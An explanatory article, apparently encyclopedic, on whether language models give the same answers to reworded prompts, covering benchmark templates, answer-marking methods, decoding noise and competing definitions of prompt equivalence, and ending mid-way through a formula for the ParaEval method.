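# Semantic consistency of language models under rephrased prompts, and whether gains from prompt design count as inconsistency

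## Prompts, benchmarks and scores

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly estimating which fragment is likely to come next. It may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another that means the same thing. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" are two wordings of the same question. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) records a case with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model correctly answered "Greek" to a factual question, but it answered "English" after one rewording and "film" after another. The rewordings came from a second model that Yu and colleagues had trained to find phrasings that provoke errors, so the case doesn't show how often ordinary users meet the problem. GPT-5, a far stronger model, also failed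 on some of these rewordings.

The small model lacked semantic consistency here, which means giving answers with the same meaning to prompts that make the same request. This matters to anyone who reads a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and its designers usually choose one wording for each question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* that the score then records how a model handled that wording, and a user who phrases the question differently may get a different result.

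Engineers can often raise a model's benchmark score by rewriting the prompt, without changing the model or the questions. If prompts that ask for the same thing should get the same answers, such a gain may be evidence of inconsistency, depending on what the engineers changed in the prompt and how they scored the answers.

### From question to score

A benchmark item is one underlying question, however it is worded, together with its correct answer. For example, an item might ask for the capital of France and offer four options: (A) Lyon, (B) Paris, (C) Marseille, (D) Nice. The evaluation program inserts the question and options into a template, the fixed text that surrounds every question in the benchmark. A template might read "Answer the following question. Give only the letter of the correct option", followed by slots for the question and options. The filled template and any worked examples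 the evaluator adds form the prompt, which is the whole text the model receives.

The model then produces an output, such as "The capital of France is Paris, so the answer is B." A script extracts the answer from this sentence, here the letter B. Extraction can go wrong when a model phrases its reply in an unexpected way, and Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, therefore instructed models to put the final answer after a fixed prefix. The program compares the extracted answer with the correct one and gives a mark *y* of 1 or 0. The score, or accuracy, is the average mark over all *N* items:

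accuracy = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

A benchmark score also depends on how the results are averaged. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects of unequal size. An evaluator can average over all the questions or average the 57 subject scores. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the two results differ by several percentage points. They also describe a 2023 comparison in which three programs, all supposedly running MMLU, gave the same models widely different scores and ranked them differently.

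Studies of wording mostly change either the template or the question. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, kept the questions fixed and wrote 12 templates that differ in how they phrase the instruction, whether they label the options with letters or numbers, and how they request the response. Faghih and colleagues kept the template and reworded the questions. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) did the same in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, using a model to rephrase each question five times and keeping the answer options in their original order. Choi also reworded questions, but tested each wording with the options in eight different orders so that an effect of the right answer's position would not be mistaken for an effect of the wording.

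Changing a benchmark's prompt template tests something different from rewording its individual questions. Every item shares the template, so a template that causes errors in the model's answers or in their extraction can lower the whole score, whereas rewording a question affects only that item. Some items gain from rewording and others lose, so the average may stay the same while many individual answers change. Scores that hardly change across templates therefore do not show that answers stay the same when users rephrase their questions.

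### Three ways of marking an answer

With multiple-choice items, an evaluator can mark a model without letting it write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The evaluation program can feed the model the prompt *x*, followed by each option in turn, and read off how probable the model makes that option. For an option *y* made up of *k* tokens, the log-likelihood is

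log *p*(*y* | *x*) = log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₖ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁)

and the option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. Each extra token adds another negative term, which puts long options at a disadvantage. An option of two tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of 0.25 and loses to a one-token option with probability 0.4. If the evaluator divides each log-likelihood by the number of tokens, the longer option wins, with −0.69 against −0.92. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics questions, uses a length correction for this reason. How best to make the correction is partly arbitrary, according to *In Case You Missed It* (2024), and the choice affects how models rank.

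Comparing probabilities suits base models, which have learned only to continue text and may not answer a question when asked. For models trained further as assistants, evaluators more often mark the written answer, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Many companies that sell access to a model over the internet also hide its probabilities, which rules out comparing them. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* compared probabilities for models with public weights and marked generated text for closed ones, so part of any gap between the two groups' scores may come from the difference in scoring method.

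The obvious way to mark a written answer is to match its text by rule. The simplest rule accepts a response only if it matches the correct answer character for character. More tolerant rules search the response for a letter or number, or convert it to a standard form before comparing. For MATH, a set of maths problems, Hua and colleagues used software that simplifies algebraic expressions first, so that different notations for the same quantity count as equal. If the score drops because a rule fails to recognise a correct answer, the drop is a scoring artefact, since the meaning of the answer has not changed.

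A second language model can also act as a judge. Given the question, the correct answer and the response, it decides whether the response agrees with the correct answer in meaning. Hua and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on reworded questions, used four judges for factual questions. Each judge labelled a response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a label counted only if at least three judges, including the two stronger ones, agreed on it.

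Suppose the template asks for a letter and the model writes "Paris, of course". A script that looks for a letter gives a 0, while a competent judge model gives a 1. A comparison of the probabilities of the answer options ignores the written answer and could give either score. Judge models cope well with synonyms and unexpected formats, but they introduce a circularity that Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem, because the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being evaluated. Human markers avoid this circularity, but they cost much more and also make mistakes.

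### Decoding and noise

When a model writes text, the evaluator has to choose how to turn its probabilities into tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Random sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after a setting called temperature has adjusted the probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the model's raw score for token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*). A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a temperature close to zero puts almost all the probability on the top token, so evaluators describe greedy decoding as running a model at temperature 0. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that models did better with greedy decoding than with sampling on most of the benchmarks it covered.

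Sampling also produces differences unrelated to wording. If a model answers an item correctly in 70% of samples, two runs with the same prompt will differ in correctness with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A researcher who sampled one answer per wording could easily mistake this noise for an effect of the wording. Many studies avoid this noise by using greedy decoding.

In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih and colleagues compared the effect of rewording a question with the noise from repeated sampling. They used seven wordings of each question and drew five samples for each wording, with four models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording, so chance alone does not explain the effect.

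Greedy runs can also vary slightly. Computers round numbers, and the rounding errors depend on the type of processor, how many processors share the work and how many requests they handle together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports greedy runs under 12 hardware settings. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

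Identical settings do not guarantee identical scores either. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) reports differences in accuracy among ten runs of the same prompts at temperature 0. On most items, the top answer leads by enough that rounding makes no difference. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, the variation that remains at temperature 0 is confined to the few items with a near-tie. Faghih and colleagues measured the variation on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They ran four models (one of them Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode) twice over 6,596 wordings of 902 problems, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the marks changed between runs. The changes went about equally in both directions, so overall accuracy did not shift. To show that wording affects answers, a study must find changes more often than this small background rate.

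### From GPT-3 to the first multi-prompt tests

How much a prompt matters has also depended on how the model was trained. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was a base model. It could translate or answer questions if the prompt set up the right pattern, typically with a few worked examples for it to continue. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, describe how users had to supply the examples and formatting themselves, which turned prompt design into an engineering practice. This practice became commonly known as "prompt engineering".

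Instruction tuning then reduced the need for such careful prompting. Developers train a base model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, so that users can state requests directly. Because the training collections contain many tasks in many templates, Hua and colleagues found it counterintuitive that tuned models were reported to depend strongly on phrasing.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often at length, before they answer. Users of earlier models had to request these steps in the prompt, which was a well-known way to raise a score. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues switched the reasoning mode of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on and off and found that, on average, answers varied less across wordings with reasoning on, though some differences remained.

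Evaluators were slower to change their habits. Many popular benchmarks date from before chat assistants, and each evaluator had to adapt them to the new models. Biderman and colleagues showed how much the choice of adaptation could affect the scores of models from 2022 and 2023. They tested models on the same science questions from the ARC benchmark, using two common templates. One showed the model lettered options and had it choose a letter. The other, a "cloze" template, left the options out, and the evaluators compared the probabilities the model gave to each full answer as a continuation of the question. Mixtral-8x7B, an early open model from the French company Mistral, scored 81.3% with the lettered options and 56.7% without them. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older base model, did better without them, scoring 38.0% against 26.6%. Because the two templates also require different scoring, the gap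 between a model's results combines the effects of the prompt and the scoring.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) made an early large-scale case for testing models on several prompts. They observed that three leading collections, MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM, gave each task a single instruction template, and that the developers of GPT-4, Gemini and LLaMA had not disclosed the templates behind their published results. LMENTRY, a 2023 benchmark of simple language tasks, was an exception and averaged scores over three templates. Mizrahi and colleagues collected some 5,000 rewordings of instructions, tested 20 models on 39 tasks, and found that both scores and rankings changed with the wording. Replacing the word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by 28% on average and raised that of a larger version by 46%. They concluded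 that evaluators should test models on a set of templates and choose how to combine the results to suit the evaluation's purpose.

Those figures come from older, small models that few people would now choose for serious work. On some of the tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues counted only exact string matches as correct, a rule they considered somewhat strict. A model generated the new instructions, and an annotator checked each one for coherence and relevance to the task, discarding 10% of those for LMENTRY and nearly 16% of those for a set of harder tasks from BIG-bench.

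## What semantic consistency means

When a model answers two prompts differently, it is inconsistent only if the prompts made the same request. Semantic consistency is therefore a conditional property: if two prompts are equivalent, the model's answers to them are equivalent too. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, write the condition with the sign ~ for "means the same as" and *g*(*p*) for the text that a model produces from a prompt *p* under greedy decoding:

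if *p* ~ *q*, then *g*(*p*) ~ *g*(*q*), for all prompts *p* and *q*

There are two ways to dispute a finding of inconsistency. The prompts may not have asked for quite the same thing, which would justify different answers, or the answers may have looked different but meant the same.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, generalise the condition. A researcher picks a relation *R* between prompts and a relation *S* between answers. A model scores −1 on a pair of prompts if *R* holds between the prompts but *S* does not hold between its answers, and 0 otherwise. If *R* is sameness of meaning, a model's answers to two prompts that differ in meaning can't count as inconsistent, however different the answers are.

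Chen and colleagues doubt that any model could meet such a condition for every possible prompt, so researchers report how often it holds over a sample. They also treat ~ as transitive: if *p* means the same as *q*, and *q* the same as *r*, then *p* means the same as *r*. This assumption may not hold over a long chain of small changes, because twenty light rewordings in a row may each seem to preserve the meaning while the last differs in meaning from the first. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues avoided the problem by checking every rewording against the original question.

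### From single words to free text

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gave the definition that most later work builds on. The paper studied BERT and similar models, which predict a missing word in a sentence. Given "*Seinfeld* originally aired on ___" and "*Seinfeld* premiered on ___", a consistent model fills both blanks with the same network. If it fills one with NBC and the other with ABC, it contradicts itself.

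Elazar and colleagues' test set, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where someone was born. Experts compiled the patterns, and graduate students who checked a sample accepted 95.5% of the sample as paraphrases. For each fact, Elazar and colleagues compared a model's predictions for every pair of patterns and counted the share of pairs that agreed. The larger BERT model's predictions agreed on 61.1% of pairs on average, even though it only had to choose from a list of plausible answers.

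Comparing single words is easy, but a chat assistant may answer in a paragraph. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, therefore replaced the test for identical words with a function *f* that rates how far two answers agree in meaning, from 0 to 1. If a model gives the answers *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ to *n* equivalent prompts, its consistency is the average agreement over all pairs of answers:

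consistency = (1 / (*n*(*n* − 1))) × Σ *f*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ), summed over all *i* and *j* with *i* ≠ *j*

If *f* is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the formula gives the measure of Elazar and colleagues. Suppose a model answers four wordings of a question with "Paris", "Paris", "The capital is Paris" and "Lyon". Three of the six pairs of answers agree in meaning, so the consistency is 0.5. Only one pair matches word for word, so exact matching would give 0.17. The wrong answer lowers the consistency in meaning from 1 to 0.5 because it disagrees with the other three.

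The sum counts each pair in both directions because agreement may depend on direction. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "German politician" entails "politician", but not the other way around. In *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues, 2023), an entailment model scored this pair 0.588 in one direction and 0.075 in the other.

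To find a good *f*, Raj and colleagues had three volunteers label 903 pairs of answers as consistent or inconsistent. Ratings based on entailment matched the human labels best, with a rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.32 for word overlap. Raj and colleagues also warned against relying on similarity, because similar answers can be inconsistent. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" share almost all their words but contradict each other. Any error in *f* also causes an error in the consistency score. A follow-up, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023), uses a second language model to judge whether each pair of answers is equivalent.

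Rabinovich and colleagues returned to factual questions with short answers, where it is easier to tell whether two answers agree. They had noticed that automatic rewording tools sometimes change a question's meaning. One tool turned "Who is the composer of 'Perfect'?" into "Who is the vocalist of 'Perfect'?", and a model could correctly name a different person for each. So they wrote the rewordings by hand, as templates for each type of question, and expanded about 14,000 questions into more than 118,000. For example, a consistent model gives the same answer to "What is Stevie Cameron's occupation?", "What job does Stevie Cameron do?" and "What does Stevie Cameron earn a living as?"

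### When two prompts are equivalent

The strictest criterion requires both prompts to have the same literal meaning. The rules Yu and colleagues gave their judge model come close to this. A reworded question could change the word order, style and individual words, but it had to name the same main entities, and it could not add a condition or alter a number, date or relationship. Faghih and colleagues had one model check that each rewording asked for exactly the same information, and a second model check that the original and the rewording entailed each other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs that passed agreed in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

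Elazar and colleagues deliberately used a looser standard. They accepted "quasi-paraphrases", a linguistics term for expressions that people use to convey the same thing even if they are not logically equivalent. Few pairs of natural sentences would qualify if strict equivalence were required.

A second criterion is shared intent. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, call two prompts intent-aligned if their writers designed them to get responses based on the same goal, intent or meaning, even if the prompts differ in wording, template or minor spelling errors. This fits how people communicate, since a listener usually responds to what a speaker wants. But intent is not always clear from the text. Someone who types "capital of France" probably wants the name of a city, but could want an essay on Paris.

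In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change to a prompt as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the change removes no information needed to reach it. This criterion suits benchmarks, where every item has a correct answer. It allows typos, extra spaces, added emotional phrases and personas, which are instructions to answer in the role of a certain kind of person. They point out that a model may split two versions of a prompt into very different tokens and process them differently internally, but they consider this irrelevant to a user who expects the same answer to both.

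The criterion works for small changes to an existing question. It would be far too broad if applied to any two questions, because "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 1924 Summer Olympics?" have the same correct answer. It also doesn't limit what can be added to a prompt. Adding a strong hint makes the item easier, but it doesn't change the correct answer or remove any information.

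The table compares these criteria on five small changes to a multiple-choice question about the capital of France.

| Change | Same literal meaning | Same intent | Same correct answer, no needed information removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typo, such as "captial" | Yes, if readers can recognise the word | Yes | Yes, unless the typo damages a number, symbol or key term |
| The same options in a new order | Yes | Yes | Yes for the option's text, no for its letter |
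| Options numbered 1 to 4 instead of lettered A to D | Yes, apart from the labels | Yes | Yes for the option's text, no for its label |
| "Could you please tell me …?" | Strictly no, because it asks whether the model is able to tell | Yes | Yes |
| "Think step by step" added at the end | No, because it adds an instruction | Open to dispute | Yes |

Equivalent prompts sometimes require different outputs, as when the answer options are reordered. If Paris moves from B to D, a model that chose Paris must switch from "B" to "D" to keep the same answer. Pres and colleagues distinguish invariance, where a change to the input should leave the output unchanged, from equivariance, where it should change the output in a matching way. Here, the choice of city should be invariant and the letter equivariant. The same applies when an evaluator replaces the letters with numbers.

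The criteria disagree most sharply over adding "think step by step" to a prompt. The user wants to know the same fact with or without the phrase, but the longer prompt also asks for written reasoning, which uses extra computation and may lead to a better answer. The two prompts would be equivalent under the criterion of Romanou and colleagues, but not under the rules of Yu and colleagues, because one has an extra condition. If the added phrase corrects an answer, a researcher could therefore report an inconsistency under the first criterion or an effect of a different request under the second.

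Someone has to judge whether two prompts meet the chosen criterion, and some researchers treat the judgment of people or models as a criterion in itself. That judgment depends on what the judges are asked. Faghih and colleagues asked people whether two questions "ask the exact same thing". Romanou and colleagues asked whether a change had removed or altered crucial information, so that the question no longer reliably had the same answer. Their three experts gave the same label in 89% of cases, and GPT-5, acting as a judge, found only five failures in 2,400 altered questions. In some of these, the change had split a phrase such as "greater than" or deleted a small word such as "of" from a statement about quantities.

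Automatic similarity scores can look better than human judgements of the same prompts. To compute such a score, a program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares reworded instructions for judge models. The instructions' embeddings had an average similarity of 0.93, above the usual threshold of 0.80. Three annotators rated whether each pair of prompts required the same evaluation task, giving an average of 76 out of 100. The paper describes this as highly equivalent, but some pairs may still give the judge different tasks. A similarity of 0.93 does not mean that 93% of the pairs are equivalent, and a "composer" question and a "vocalist" question would probably score high too.

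The tested model can also write the equivalent prompts itself. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase or translate a question and then had it answer both versions. Their reasoning draws on the philosopher Gottlob Frege's observation that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it in different ways. A person who doesn't know that both names refer to Venus may give different answers about the two "stars" without being inconsistent. This kind of ignorance is a weaker excuse for a model that produced the second wording itself as a restatement of the first. The model could still change the question's meaning by accident, so Ohmer and colleagues also checked the quality of its paraphrases and translations.

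### When two answers are equivalent

A model may answer "B", "(B) Paris", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" to four wordings of the same multiple-choice question. These answers mean the same thing, so the model is semantically consistent, even if a script that looks for a lone letter accepts only the first. If the prompt asked for a letter alone, the other three answers don't follow the requested format, and an evaluator can record that error separately from any change in the answer. When two prompts request different formats, such as a letter and a full explanation, the outputs should look different, and an evaluator can compare only the answers they contain.

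How much two answers can differ and still count as consistent depends on the task. Faghih and colleagues converted numbers to a standard form so that 0.25 and 1/4 counted as the same answer. Ohmer and colleagues compared answers across languages, where "yes" in English and "ja" in German agree. Long answers are harder to compare because they may agree on the main point and differ on details.

Elazar and colleagues required only that a model's answers not contradict each other. They did not count it as a contradiction if a model named a city as someone's birthplace under one wording and the country containing that city under another, because both answers can be true. These answers would fail the stronger requirement of equivalence in meaning, because the city is more specific. Under the weaker requirement, a model could avoid every contradiction by answering very little, since "I don't know"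 doesn't contradict "Paris". Pres and colleagues raise this problem for training, where a model rewarded only for consistency might become so cautious that it is useless.

Many benchmark studies record only whether each answer is correct and look for items where this changes. This method misses inconsistency between different wrong answers. In the example from Yu and colleagues, the answers "Greek", "English" and "film" all differ, so their consistency by the formula of Raj and colleagues is 0. But "English" and "film" are both incorrect, so comparing only correctness would count one of the three pairs as consistent. Chatterjee and colleagues object to measuring sensitivity by changes in accuracy for the same reason. They note that a model that repeats one wrong answer is much steadier than one that gives a new wrong answer each time.

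They go further and count a model as sensitive if its probability of giving an answer changes with the wording, even when the answer stays the same. Such a change may be an early sign that another rewording would change the answer, but so far the model still meets the definition of semantic consistency.

### Accuracy, repetition and logic

A model can be consistently wrong. In the test by Rabinovich and colleagues, a model that answers "politician" to every wording of a question about Stevie Cameron's occupation would be perfectly consistent, although Cameron was a journalist. Ohmer and colleagues give the example of a model that names the capital of Morocco as "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German. The two answers agree, but the capital is Rabat. As an extreme case for comparison, Elazar and colleagues included a program that always guessed the most common answer for each relation,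 which was 100% consistent and 23% accurate.

If a question has only one correct answer, a model that answers it correctly under every wording is also consistent. When accuracy is less than perfect, the evidence is mixed on whether it rises with consistency. Rabinovich and colleagues found that types of question with more consistent answers also tended to have more accurate ones, although answers about religion were often consistent and wrong. Elazar and colleagues found that models were more consistent on facts they got right under at least one pattern than on facts they got right under none (65% against 48% for the larger BERT model). Raj and colleagues found almost no correlation between consistency and accuracy. Their result may differ because they used TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and a model that has learned a popular falsehood can repeat it under any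 wording.

Consistency across wordings also differs from stability across repeated runs of one prompt. Rabinovich and colleagues measured consistency by comparing greedy answers to different wordings, and what they called certainty by comparing ten sampled answers to the same wording. A model can answer each wording the same way every time and still give different answers to different wordings. Raj and colleagues measured how much sampling lowers a consistency score. When a paraphrase detector judged whether answers agreed, agreement among GPT-3's answers fell from 62% with greedy decoding to 54% with sampling. For OPT-2.7B, a much smaller model, it fell from 38% to 14%.

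Readers can't tell from a paper's terms which property the researchers measured. *Evaluating Consistencies in LLM responses through a Semantic Clustering of Question Answering* (2024) uses "semantic consistency" for agreement among answers to a fixed question, and leaves rewording the question to future work. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly accepted definition. They divide consistency into formal types, which rest on logical rules, and informal types, which include applying the same moral values or social norms in similar situations. They describe semantic consistency as one of the most widely used concepts and give it a formal rule like that of Chen and colleagues: *f*(*X*) = *f*(*Y*) if *X* and *Y* mean the same thing.

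Other formal types of consistency concern questions that differ in meaning but have logically connected answers. Negational consistency requires opposite answers to a statement and its negation, so a model that accepts "A golden retriever is a dog" must reject "A golden retriever is not a dog". Under transitive consistency, a model that accepts that *X* implies *Y* and that *Y* implies *Z* must also accept that *X* implies *Z*. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) uses BECEL, a collection of tests that separates paraphrased inputs from negated inputs and from inputs with two sentences swapped. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) adds tests of mutually exclusive statements. A model could pass all the paraphrase tests and fail these other tests, because paraphrase tests only compare answers to the same question.

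Chen and colleagues study a borderline case, in which two questions are equivalent only given the model's own earlier answer. If a model names *Everything Everywhere All at Once* as the best film of 2022, it should give the same running time for "the best movie of 2022" as for that film by name. Someone who prefers another film would rightly answer the two questions differently. Chen and colleagues count a mismatch in the model's answers as a failure of "self-consistency", their name for the general property of giving equivalent answers to equivalent prompts.

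"Self-consistency" is also the name of a popular voting method, in which the evaluator samples several written solutions to one prompt and takes the most common final answer. This often raises accuracy, but it does nothing to make the answers to different wordings agree. Suppose a model answers A in 60% of samples under one wording and B in 60% under another, with no other answers. Single samples from the two wordings disagree with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. With a vote over many samples, the model almost always answers A to the first wording and B to the second, so the two answers nearly always disagree.

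### Questions with several acceptable answers

"Which country shares a border with Greece?" has more than one correct answer, so a model that says "Albania" to one wording and "Bulgaria" to another is right both times. Elazar and colleagues left relations with several correct answers out of their consistency score. They reported separately whether the model gave the same answer each time, which they called determinism. A later study of the same test set, ParaRel, also leaves these relations out. That study, *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), calls what ParaRel measures on them "plausibility". A change between two correct answers is not evidence that the model misunderstood a wording, though a person consulting a reference work may still want a fixed answer.

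In other cases, the acceptable answers are mutually exclusive. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, built such cases from number sequences. The sequence 7, 11, 15 can continue with 19 if the rule is to add four each time, or with another 15 if the rule combines the binary digits of two numbers. Both rules fit the numbers shown, so both answers are acceptable, but only one can be the next term.

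Bartsch and colleagues gave each model a list of the permitted rule types and some worked examples. They asked for the next number in one prompt and for the rule, as a line of code, in a separate prompt. They ran the code to check whether the rule produced the number the model had chosen. A model that answered 19 and gave the add-four rule was consistent, and so was a model that answered 15 and gave the binary rule. A model that answered 19 and gave the binary rule was inconsistent, although the number and the rule were each acceptable on their own.

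| Model | Consistent pairs of answers | Expected from random choice among valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 15% |

These results come from OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, which newer models have long surpassed in general ability. The models' answers in separate conversations matched far more often than chance would predict. Even telling the models to choose at random among the possible rules had little effect on how often the answers matched. But number sequences are an artificial task, as Bartsch and colleagues acknowledge, and the figures may not carry over to ambiguity in ordinary language. The experiment also compared two different requests with connected answers, one for the next number and one for the rule, rather than two wordings of the same request. The figures therefore measure a kind of logical consistency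 and are weak evidence of how the models would handle paraphrases.

The design helps determine what one can reasonably expect of a model when a question is ambiguous. A model need not prefer one acceptable reading over another, and if two wordings suggest different readings, different answers may be justified. Prompts that leave the task or the format open often raise this problem. Once a model has adopted a reading, however, its answers under that reading should be consistent with each other. Whether it should also adopt the same reading across wordings depends on the use. Faghih and colleagues accept variation in summaries and creative writing but not in work where decisions depend on the answer, and Novikova and colleagues note that varied answers can help with brainstorming.

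A model can also avoid the choice by giving all the acceptable answers, in which case rewording the prompt should not change its reply. When Bartsch and colleagues asked the models to list every valid continuation or rule, the models rarely listed wrong ones, but even the best results covered only 41% of the valid continuations and 49% of the valid rules.

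## How much answers change with wording

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) gives one of the highest estimates of prompt sensitivity. Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capitalisation, spacing and separators. These changes moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points, according to Faghih and colleagues, who cite the result in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Typical swings were smaller, and the models tested are now obsolete.

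A swing of 76 points means that a model was marked correct on most questions in one format and on few in another. The format may have disrupted the model and changed its answers. Or the model may have answered correctly throughout, but the marking method failed to recognise its answers in some formats, which would make the swing a scoring artefact.

### Changing the template and the marking

Hua and colleagues tested these explanations by scoring the same models in two ways. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates per benchmark and greedy decoding. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the traditional method compared the probabilities of the answer options, for the open models only. In the second method, a judge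 model scored what each model wrote.

The two methods gave very different results for Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions. When Hua and colleagues compared probabilities, the model's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge marked the written answers, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the probabilities under the worst template gave almost no information about what the model knew.

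One of the templates suggests how this could happen. Its instruction was to reply with the sentence "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction gives most of its probability to the word "I" at the start of its reply. An evaluator who compares how likely the reply is to start with each option would therefore learn little about the model's choice.

Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and compared the rankings, using Spearman's rank correlation:

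ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*K*(*K*² − 1))

Here *K* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. ρ is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8. The table shows the average ρ over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Traditional marking | Judge model |
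|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | all 7 | none available | 0.81 |

On ARC-Challenge, switching from lettered to numbered options reversed the ranking of the four open models, but the ranking hardly changed when a judge model marked the answers. On MATH, where traditional marking already recognised different notations for the same answer, the judge made no difference, so good marking rules can be as consistent as a judge model.

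Even with the judge, the correlation between rankings of the four open models on GPQA reached only 0.50. It rose to 0.90 when Hua and colleagues included the three commercial models, probably because models that differ more in ability are easier to rank.

Hua and colleagues repeated the comparison with two older models to check whether newer models had become steadier. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points under traditional marking to 1.8 with a judge, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Traditional marking had missed many of this model's correct answers too.

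The judge can also add variation to the scores. When Gemini 2.0 Flash marked its own answers to ARC-Challenge, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across prompt templates, compared with 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. For the other six models, the choice of judge changed the standard deviation by no more than 0.2 points.

### The wording of the answer options

Marking by probability also makes a score depend on how the benchmark's designers phrased the options. A model may give the correct option a low probability because the wording is unusual, even if it has learned the fact. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained models from scratch to measure this effect. They used a model to translate a large collection of English text into Spanish, then trained English models on the original and Spanish models on the translation,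 at sizes of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

They also translated English text into Spanish and back, then trained another 1-billion-parameter English model on the result. Its training data had the same content as the ordinary English model's, but in different words. It scored 70.0% on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, compared with 72.3% for the ordinary model. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 40.1%, compared with 44.5%.

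Janeiro and colleagues attribute these gaps to phrasing and propose a method called ParaEval to remove them. A second model writes up to five alternative phrasings of every option, right or wrong, and each option then competes with its most probable phrasing. If *a*ᵢ₀ is the original text of option *i* and *a*ᵢ₁ to *a*ᵢₖ are the alternatives, its score for a question *q* is

max( log *p*(*a*ᵢ₀ | *q*), log *p*(*a*ᵢ₁ | *q*), …, log *p*(*a*ᵢₖ | *q*) )

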